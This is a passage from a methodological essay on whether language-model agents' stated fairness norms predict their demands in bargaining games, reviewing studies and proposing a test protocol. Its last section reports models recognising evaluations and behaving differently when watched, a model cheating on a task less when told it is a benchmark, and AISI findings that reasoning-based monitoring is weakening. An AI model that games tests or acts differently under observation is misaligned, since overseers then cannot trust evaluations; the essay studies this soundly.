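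By this measure, greedy agents opened almost exactly as instructed. The three even splits they proposed scored about $2 worse than their other openings. Since keeping $5 is $2 short of the $7 minimum, the other openings must have met it with hardly an exception. Selfless agents were less consistent. The same arithmetic implies that they kept about $4 in the proposals they labelled "generous", a dollar too much, while those they labelled "very generous" were nearly always within range. (A regression elsewhere in the paper, which uses separate code for the score, puts greedy openings 62 cents further from expectation than fair ones. That is hard to reconcile with the analysis by label.)

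Acceptances were harder to score. Greedy responders accepted shares about as close to their standard as fair responders did, while selfless responders accepted shares 74 cents further from theirs. But a selfless responder who accepts a gift of all $10 scores 6, as though it had been selfish, when it may only have gone along with a selfless proposer. In an extreme case from one version of the game, a selfless copy of Claude Opus 4.8 offered everything and another selfless copy refused until the last round. Neither would take the money, so their demands were incompatible with a deal.

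Yadav and colleagues note that greedy proposers ended up with only 60–64% on average, and suspect that training for cooperation keeps models from acting out extreme roles. A simpler explanation is that the other side bargained. In a follow-up with newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 played a greedy proposer against fair and greedy responders. Its opening demands had a deviation score of zero, which means they were at least $7, and after almost five rounds it finished with 50%. Yadav and colleagues describe this as proposing an even split, but the model started higher and lowered its demands when the alternative was nothing. Against selfless responders, who accepted at once, it kept 89–90%. Its assigned belief was the same in each case, and its final share depended on what the other side would accept.

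An October 2026 revision of the paper withdrew the finding that greedy proposers match human norms better when they depart from their assigned strategy. The analysis had mistakenly compared real proposals with types of proposal that no agent had made. The corrected results give fairly good evidence that an assigned belief moves a model's opening demands in the expected direction.

They reveal little about any norm the models already held. The prompt defined fairness as equal sharing, so a fair agent that asked for half was following instructions. "Greedy" describes a motive without defining what is fair. The prompt also told every proposer to maximise its own share, which contradicts selflessness. One selfless agent, run on Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned that an even split was the best compromise between these instructions, then proposed to keep $8.

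### Principles without a share

Self-interest can't explain the mismatches in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), because the agents negotiated over hospital resources for eight patients and got nothing themselves. One agent drew on texts about an ethical framework, supplied by a retrieval system. The other had no framework or, in some debates, was told to discriminate between patients by age, race or other personal characteristics. They argued for three rounds, and then each submitted a final allocation. Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

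Each framework had its own measure. The utilitarian measure adds up the patients' chances of survival, each multiplied by the fraction of that patient's needs that the allocation meets. The egalitarian measure is the Gini coefficient, and the Rawlsian measure is the fraction of needs met for the worst-off patient. The table shows how agents with each of five frameworks scored when negotiating with an agent that had none. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people, and care ethics emphasises vulnerability and relationships.

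| Assigned framework | Expected survival (higher is better) | Gini (lower is better) | Worst-off patient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian | 5.541 | 0.227 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.131 | 0.703 |

The utilitarian agent ranked third on the utilitarian measure, the egalitarian agent third on equality, and the Rawlsian agent fourth on concern for the worst-off. Chaki and colleagues infer that the models have a built-in leaning toward prioritarianism, which the assigned texts did not remove.

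The results in the table may simply reflect poor optimisation. The prioritarian and care-ethics agents beat the other three on all three measures, so those three could have done better by their own standards without doing worse on the other measures. Leaning toward another principle should normally lower an agent's score on the measure of its assigned one.

The scoring may also favour some frameworks by accident. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so an agent that gives everyone a little medicine will outscore one that gives full doses to fewer patients. The survival scores also seem too high. Chaki and colleagues drew each patient's chance of survival uniformly between 0 and 1, so the score for eight patients should average about 4 even if every need is met, yet all five scores are close to 5 or above it.

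The final allocations reflect concessions as well as principles. When the Rawlsian agent faced a discriminating opponent, its score for the worst-off patient fell from 0.668 to 0.593. A researcher who saw only the last round would underestimate how strongly the agent had favoured that patient at the start.

In the experiment, an agent assigned a norm could miss the best allocation under that norm even when it had no share at stake. This is the experiment's main relevance to the link between norms and demands. If the same agent later demanded too much for itself, the excess could include this error as well as a markup.

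Elicited norms have a similar weakness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences shift with how a prompt presents the options, and argues that a model can reason well without having stable preferences. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of models, cites evidence of a systematic gap between models' stated moral principles and their applied judgments. If a model's demand differs from its earlier answer as a spectator, the change in wording alone could explain the difference.

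### What post-training may add

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually post-train it to give answers that people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. Of these, 1,788 were decisions to accept or reject a division of money.

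In the bargaining game, players took turns proposing a division, and the money lost value with each round of delay. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the history of a game up to a decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject". The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 75 of the 79 pairs they could compare. In another game, where players haggled over a price, the base model did better in 25 of 26 pairs.

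Post-trained models predicted first-round bargaining decisions better than base models, winning 61 comparisons to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Post-trained models also did better at predicting one-shot games and choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions toward behaviour that people endorse and away from the retaliation and bluffing that appear once people have a history with each other. Telling the models to take a fair or a selfish point of view made little difference, and base models still won more than 94% of these comparisons.

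This suggests that some of what looks like a model's norm comes from post-training. If so, a question about a fair division, which resembles a textbook problem, might bring out the answer favored in post-training, while in a long negotiation the model might draw on other patterns it learned from text. Its demands would then differ from its stated norm even if it had no self-interest. This hypothesis is plausible but untested, because Shapira and colleagues measured predictions of people's choices, which they stress is a different task from playing the game.

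Shapira and colleagues also use "normative" for both behaviour that people approve of, such as sharing fairly, and the equilibrium of game theory, which post-trained models' predictions matched more closely in one-shot games. These can differ greatly, since the standard equilibrium of the ultimatum game gives the proposer nearly everything. They also scored predictions by correlation, so overestimating every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would not lower a model's score. Their results therefore can't show whether post-trained models expect people to be fairer than they really are.

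If post-training makes a model worse at predicting its opponent after the first round, its later demands could rise above or fall below its norm even though its view of what is fair stays the same.

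## How should the test be run on language model agents?

If a model gives C 50 tokens as a spectator and then demands 70 in C's place, the extra 20 could come from a change in what the model considers fair, a markup on that amount, a wrong guess about the other side, or the different wording. The protocol proposed below is meant to separate these explanations. It combines parts of the human experiments with lessons from research on models.

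What a model calls fair may be only weakly linked to what it demands. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) reports that models' scores on personality and attitude questionnaires often fail to predict how they behave in interactive tasks.

### Games that separate the norms

The four division rules give different results in the token example because of three asymmetries: what a token is worth to each party, how many tokens each can use, and how many each earned. A researcher can keep each asymmetry, reverse it so that A and B trade places, or remove it, which makes 27 games. In ten of these, at least one rule gives a party more tokens than it can use. For example, if B earned 80 tokens but can use only 60, proportional division would leave 20 unused. The remaining 17 are one symmetric game and eight mirror-image pairs.

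The mirror images show whether a model favours the party the prompt names first. The symmetric game provides a baseline because all four rules give each side 50 tokens. If a model follows any of these rules, any amount it demands above 50 is judgment shift, markup or noise.

These games can't distinguish the Nash solution from an even split of the tokens, because both give A 50 every time. Adding a game in which A keeps 20 tokens if there is no deal would separate them, since the Nash solution then gives A 60. The researcher should also consider the rule that maximises total value, which several models favoured when they divided items. The 17 games already separate this rule from equal money, because the two rules give more tokens to opposite sides whenever a token is worth more to one side than to the other.

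Tokens have an advantage over jackets and rum barrels because a division of tokens is a single number, so a model is less likely to fail to pick the division it prefers. The researcher can still check, in a separate conversation, whether the model correctly calculates what each party would earn from a given division.

Models may also fill in facts that the prompt leaves out. In Lin's example, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 assumes that competitors' prices have changed too. Similarly, a model might assume that tokens are worth more to B because B is poor, and so give B more. The prompt should explain each difference and describe the parties as otherwise alike.

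### Six answers, each from a fresh context

A model's context is the text it can read when it answers, including its own earlier replies. A researcher can give a model a fresh context for every question, which is impossible with people. In each game, the model answers six questions.

| Question | The model's position | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator | Gets nothing; C and D share the tokens | A division |
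| Arbitrator | Gets nothing; C and D have made claims | A ruling |
| Veil of ignorance | Will be A or B with equal chance | A division |
| Fair share | Is A, or is B | The share it calls fair for itself |
| Expectation | Is A, or is B, and is about to bargain | The other side's likely demand |
| Demand | Is A, or is B, in the Nash demand game | Its own demand |

The first three answers measure the impartial norm. The spectator's division should be the main measure, because the other two involve something besides fairness. An arbitrator may give weight to the claims, so the researcher should vary the claims at random and hide them in some cases. A model behind the veil faces a gamble, so the researcher should also offer it the same gamble with nobody else involved. For example, the model could choose between an even chance of $50 or $100 and an even chance of $40 or $120. If its choices among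 such gambles match its choices behind the veil, the veil may have measured its attitude to risk.

Some models may refuse to name a single fair division but still be willing to say which of two divisions is fairer. Lin describes a similar case, in which GPT-4 failed a test when asked whether a character knew something but succeeded when asked which was more likely.

Both sides of a demand game choose at the same time, so the models don't need to interact. The researcher can collect each model's demands as A and as B against "another AI agent" and pair them afterwards. Ten models provide 20 sets of demands and 100 pairings, including each model against itself.

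### Two models and 100 tokens

Suppose that in the original token game, model 1's norm is equal money, which gives A 66.7 tokens, while model 2's norm gives A 50. Model 1 plays A and demands 72 tokens, and model 2 plays B and demands 55. The deal fails because the demands total 127, which is 27 more than the 100 tokens available.

| | Impartial norm for that seat | Demand | Above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
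| Model 1 as A | 66.7 | 72.0 | 5.3 |
| Model 2 as B | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **116.7** | **127.0** | **10.3** |
| Model 2 as A | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| Model 1 as B | 33.3 | 38.6 | 5.3 |
| **Total** | **83.3** | **93.6** | **10.3** |

The two norms add up to 116.7 tokens, so 16.7 tokens of the excess come from normative disagreement. The other 10.3 are what the models demanded above their norms. The fair-share question lets us divide that amount further. If model 1's answer is that 69 tokens is fair for itself as A, the 5.3 tokens it demanded above its norm consist of a judgment shift of 2.3 and a markup of 3.

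The lower half of the table shows the same models after swapping seats. Each adds as much to its norm as before, and the models disagree just as much about fairness, but each norm now favours the other side. The demands so total only 93.6, which leaves 6.4 tokens unclaimed.

Swapping seats also allows a check that doesn't rely on the models' statements about fairness. The average of the two results, 27 and −6.4, is the amount the models added, 10.3. Half the difference between them is the normative disagreement, 16.7. This works if each model adds the same amount in both seats, or if one seat raises both models' demands equally.

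If a model changes its principle to suit its seat, the check gives a different number. Suppose model 1 still demands 72 as A but demands 55 as B, on the grounds that an even split is fair. After the swap, the demands total 110, so the excess over 100 falls from 27 to 10. Half of that drop is 8.5, only about half of the disagreement that the spectator answers implied.

### Predicting demands from norms

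One game can't show whether norms generally carry over to demands. For that, the researcher can run a regression, which fits a line through the results from many games and models:

demand = constant + slope × share given by the impartial norm.

The table shows what three different lines predict for seats to which a model's norm gives 33.3, 50 and 66.7 tokens.

| | Norm gives 33.3 | Norm gives 50 | Norm gives 66.7 |
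|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, constant 5 | 38.3 | 55 | 71.7 |
| Slope 0, constant 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Slope 0.5, constant 30 | 46.7 | 55 | 63.3 |

If the slope is near one, the model's demand rises by about one token for each token its norm rises, and the constant is the amount it regularly adds to the norm. The model in the first row adds 5 tokens in every case, through a judgment shift, a markup or both. If the slope is near zero, knowing the model's norm doesn't help predict its demand. The third model seems to compromise between its norm and a fixed number. Its constant of 30 is not a markup, because it asks for 13.3 tokens more than its norm in the first column and 3.3 fewer in the last.

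A slope near one can also be misleading. If A earned most of the tokens, nearly every model may give A more when it is a spectator and demand more when it plays A. The slope would be high even if each model's own norm had no influence on its demands. Luhan and colleagues had this problem with their students, whose spectator ideals fitted the final divisions closely but were almost unrelated to their offers.

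The researcher can fix this by giving each combination of game and seat its own constant, so that models are compared in the same seat of the same game. Each model also needs its own constant, because some models demand more than others in every game and seat. The slope then depends on whether models whose norms are more generous to a seat also demand more when they occupy it. In the example, model 1 demands 17 tokens more than model 2 as A and 16.4 fewer as B, which is what a slope of one predicts once each model has its own constant. As a further check, the researcher can predict each model's demands from another model's norm. If these predictions are as accurate as those from the model's own norm, the norms contain no information specific to each model.

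This comparison is impossible if all the models have the same norm. Cookson and colleagues found similar tendencies in three models from different companies, so a pilot study should check that the models' norms differ before anyone collects thousands of demands.

A model's expectations are harder to separate from its norm. Suppose model 1 cares only about money but thinks that everyone follows equal money. As A, it expects B to demand 33.3 tokens and so demands 66.7, which is also what it would demand if it believed in equal money itself. Asking the model what it expects doesn't help, because the norm and the best reply are both 66.7. The researcher has to change the expectation, for instance by telling some copies of the model that B will demand 30 and others that B will demand 50. A model that only wants money will demand 70 in the first case and 50 in the second, while one that follows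 its norm regardless will demand the same amount in both.

### Games the researcher has not used before

A researcher who can choose among several fairness norms can usually find one that fits a model's past choices. A harder test is to infer each model's norm from its spectator answers in one set of games, then use that norm to predict the model's demands in another set.

Suppose model 1's answers consistently fit equal money, and it demands about 5 tokens more than that rule gives it when it bargains. In a new game, tokens are worth $1 to A and $3 to B, nobody has a limit, and both parties earned 50. Equal money gives A 75 tokens and B 25, so model 1 should demand about 80 as A and about 30 as B. If model 2's answers fit an even split of tokens and it also adds 5, it should demand 55 in either role. The researcher should write down these predictions before collecting the demands.

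New games also guard against mistaking a result about particular test items for a general one. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) discusses this mistake in connection with claims about GPT-4. For example, a difference in how well people handle a list of nouns and a list of verbs may be specific to those words and not hold for nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, a result from 17 games may not hold for other games. The paper also warns that intuitions about which changes to a task are harmless can be badly wrong for models, even where people's performance would stay the same. The new games should therefore vary the story as well as the numbers, and replace the tokens with hours of computing time or shares of a bill.

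### How noise hides a link

A model may give C 60 tokens in one answer and 70 in the next. The reliability of a measure is the fraction of its variation that reflects real differences and not noise like this. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, explains the classical formula, published by Spearman in 1904, for how noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

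If the true correlation between norms and demands is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for norms and 0.7 for demands, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. A researcher who ignored the noise would greatly underestimate the correlation.

Random noise in the demands makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Random noise in the norms multiplies the slope by their reliability, so with a reliability of 0.6, a true slope of one looks like 0.6. Comparing models within the same game can make this worse, because it removes much of the real variation in the norms and leaves the noise.

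If the noise is independent each time, averaging ten answers raises a reliability of 0.6 to about 0.94 and one of 0.7 to about 0.96, which raises the expected correlation from 0.52 to 0.76. But averaging answers to one prompt reduces only the variation between those answers. If the prompt's wording leads the model to give C five tokens too many, the average of a thousand answers will still be five tokens too high. The researcher should therefore ask the question in several wordings, repeating each, and estimate reliability from how well answers to different wordings agree.

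A researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square-root term, but this requires good estimates of the reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.52 and the researcher wrongly estimates the reliabilities as 0.4 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 1.16, which is impossible. Moss offers a conservative method that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities and works better than the usual methods in small samples.

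Another correction uses two separate measures of the same norm. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far people project their own choices onto AI and onto other people. A single choice may be a noisy measure of what someone wants, so the paper corrects for noise in each person's choice in one dictator problem by using their choices in three others. The corrected estimates of projection were all larger than the uncorrected ones.

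For models, the researcher could ask the spectator question in two wordings. The corrected slope is the covariance between the demand and the second answer, divided by the covariance between the two answers. On average, this cancels out noise that affects only one of the answers, but not noise that affects both, such as a habit of rounding to 50.

### Many samples from one model

Asking one model the same question 100 times shows how its answers vary, but it doesn't provide 100 agents with independent norms. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that answers from fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's range of possible answers, but they all come from the same trained network. Counting each answer as a separate participant makes the results look more certain than they are.

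Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers from each of ten models, and half of the variation in answers is between models. These 1,000 answers estimate the average across models in general about as precisely as 20 independent answers would. Collecting 1,000 answers from each model would still be equivalent to only about 20 independent answers, while doubling the number of models would raise this to about 40.

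*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that different models are not fully independent of one another either. Two versions from the same developer are likely to share much of their training, so they shouldn't count as separate tests of the same hypothesis.

The right number of models depends on the claim. To find out whether one particular model's norms predict its demands, researchers need to test that model across many games and wordings, with other models serving only as a comparison. They need models from many developers if they want to generalise to language models. Lin recommends deciding in advance what counts as an independent unit, and warns that standard corrections for grouped data can fail when there are few groups.

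Lin also recommends naming one main test, or a few, before collecting data, because trying more prompts is easy and one will eventually produce a striking result. Here the main test would be the slope in the new games, with the spectator's division as the norm. The researcher should also collect norms and demands over the same days and record the exact version of each model. Developers sometimes change a model without announcing it, and a change between collecting the norms and collecting the demands could look like a judgment shift.

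### Earlier answers and wording

Fresh contexts matter because a model's earlier answer can influence a later one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" into a model's own previous turn and measured how this changed the probability of its answer to a different question. The conversation included no instruction to be consistent. If a spectator's answer of 50 remains in the context, a later demand near 50 may only reflect that earlier answer.

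Models that act as agents often keep a record of what they have said, so the researcher should also study directly how that record influences them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) suggests a way to do so. A model tended to stick to its original answer when that answer was visible. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

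A bargaining version would show some copies of a model their own earlier division, show others the same division attributed to another model, and show the rest no division. If only the copies shown their own division move toward it, they may be keeping to a commitment, as Gächter and Riedl suspected of their students. If both groups that were shown a division move toward it, the number is probably anchoring them.

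Using the word "fair" in the spectator's question but not in the request for a demand can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model gives C 67 tokens when asked for a fair division, gives C 55 when asked only for a division, and demands 60 as A. Its demand is 7 tokens below the norm if the first answer is taken as the norm, but 5 above if the second is. The researcher should ask both questions with and without "fair" and compare answers to questions with matching wording.

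A model can apply different fairness norms when it answers freely than when it picks from a menu, as GPT-4o did when it divided items. Since a demand is an open answer, the spectator's open answer should be the main measure. A menu that contains each rule's division can then show whether the model would choose another division over its own proposal. The researcher should shuffle the options and vary their labels, since labels can affect the results. Lin cites a study in which changing "Case 1" to "(A)" dramatically altered models' moral judgments.

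### The cost of failure and the duty to a client

To find out how much the risk of a breakdown lowers demands, the researcher can vary what happens when a negotiation fails. In one version, the model decides the division alone, so there is no negotiation to fail. Another version is the standard demand game. In a third, each side keeps 20 tokens if the demands add up to more than the total.

The third version also changes what some rules recommend. In the original token game, the Nash solution still gives A 50 tokens, but giving both parties the same gain over their fallback now gives A 60 instead of 66.7. The researcher therefore has to ask the spectator question again. If model 1 now gives A 60 as a spectator and demands 70 as A, its demand exceeds its spectator allocation by 10 tokens instead of 5.3, which suggests that fear had limited its earlier demand.

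In longer negotiations, researchers can vary the cost of delay by using the games from Shapira and colleagues. A player's money keeps 80%, 90%, 95% or all of its value from one round to the next, and the two players can have different rates. The stakes range from $100 to $1 million, and some versions let the players send messages. A researcher could make delay costly for A alone and see whether A's demands fall further than the share the spectator gives A.

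Telling a model to act for someone else can raise its demands without changing its view of what is fair. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, who found that models violated fairness more when prompts pushed them hard to maximise their reward. Enforcement by a third party only partly reduced the violations.

The researcher can run three versions of the same game, in which the model plays A, negotiates for Anna in A's position, or negotiates for Anna with an instruction to get her as much as possible. If its demand rises from 72 to 85 only in the last version, and it still calls the same share fair, the instruction produced the extra 13 tokens of markup. The researcher should also have the model divide tokens between two strangers with the instruction about Anna still in place. If that division differs from the one it makes without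 the instruction, the instruction has affected its impartial judgments as well.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model will probably recognise that a prompt about dividing 100 tokens fairly between two parties is an experiment. Its answers may then depend on what it thinks the experiment measures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use.

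Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the research, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse on the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly what the test was for, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, which called for the opposite behaviour. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

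A model might demand less in a bargaining experiment that appears to test fairness, and more in one that appears to test negotiating skill. The researcher can measure this effect by adding one line to the prompt, which tells some copies of the model that the task measures fairness and others that it measures negotiating skill. The remaining copies get no such line. If a model's demand as A is 67 with the fairness line and 80 with the negotiating line, while its division as a spectator stays at 66.7, the apparent markup over the spectator division depends mostly on what the test appears to measure.

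Adding one sentence to a task can affect some models' behaviour much more than others'. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one task, but they are a good reason to run the check separately on every model.

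A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding answers whose written reasoning mentions a test may not remove every answer in which the model recognised one. The answers that remain may also come from unusual cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gives another reason for caution about relying on written reasoning. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

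Counting the mentions would also not show how much recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, which is more important. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, distinguishes this effect from how often a model recognises a test, and criticises Anthropic for reporting little about it. A model that always recognises the token game but demands 72 under all three versions of the line is less of a problem than one that rarely recognises it but drops to 50 when it does.

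More realistic tasks may make it harder for agents to tell that they are being tested. For example, two agents could divide computing time between real teams as part of a longer job. But OpenAI found that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations by their small inconsistencies, which newer models are better at spotting. In separate research, it found that its models reasoned more about how tasks are graded or supervised as training went on, in games as well as in evaluations.

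OpenAI also found that models that scored better on the warnings test still tended to behave better in real use, even though the test gave the wrong overall level. The same may be true of bargaining. If recognising the test lowers every model's demands by about 5 tokens, the estimated markups will be about 5 tokens too low, but the slope won't change. If recognising the test makes all the models demand an even split, the slope will fall toward zero, even for models whose norms would predict their demands in a real negotiation.
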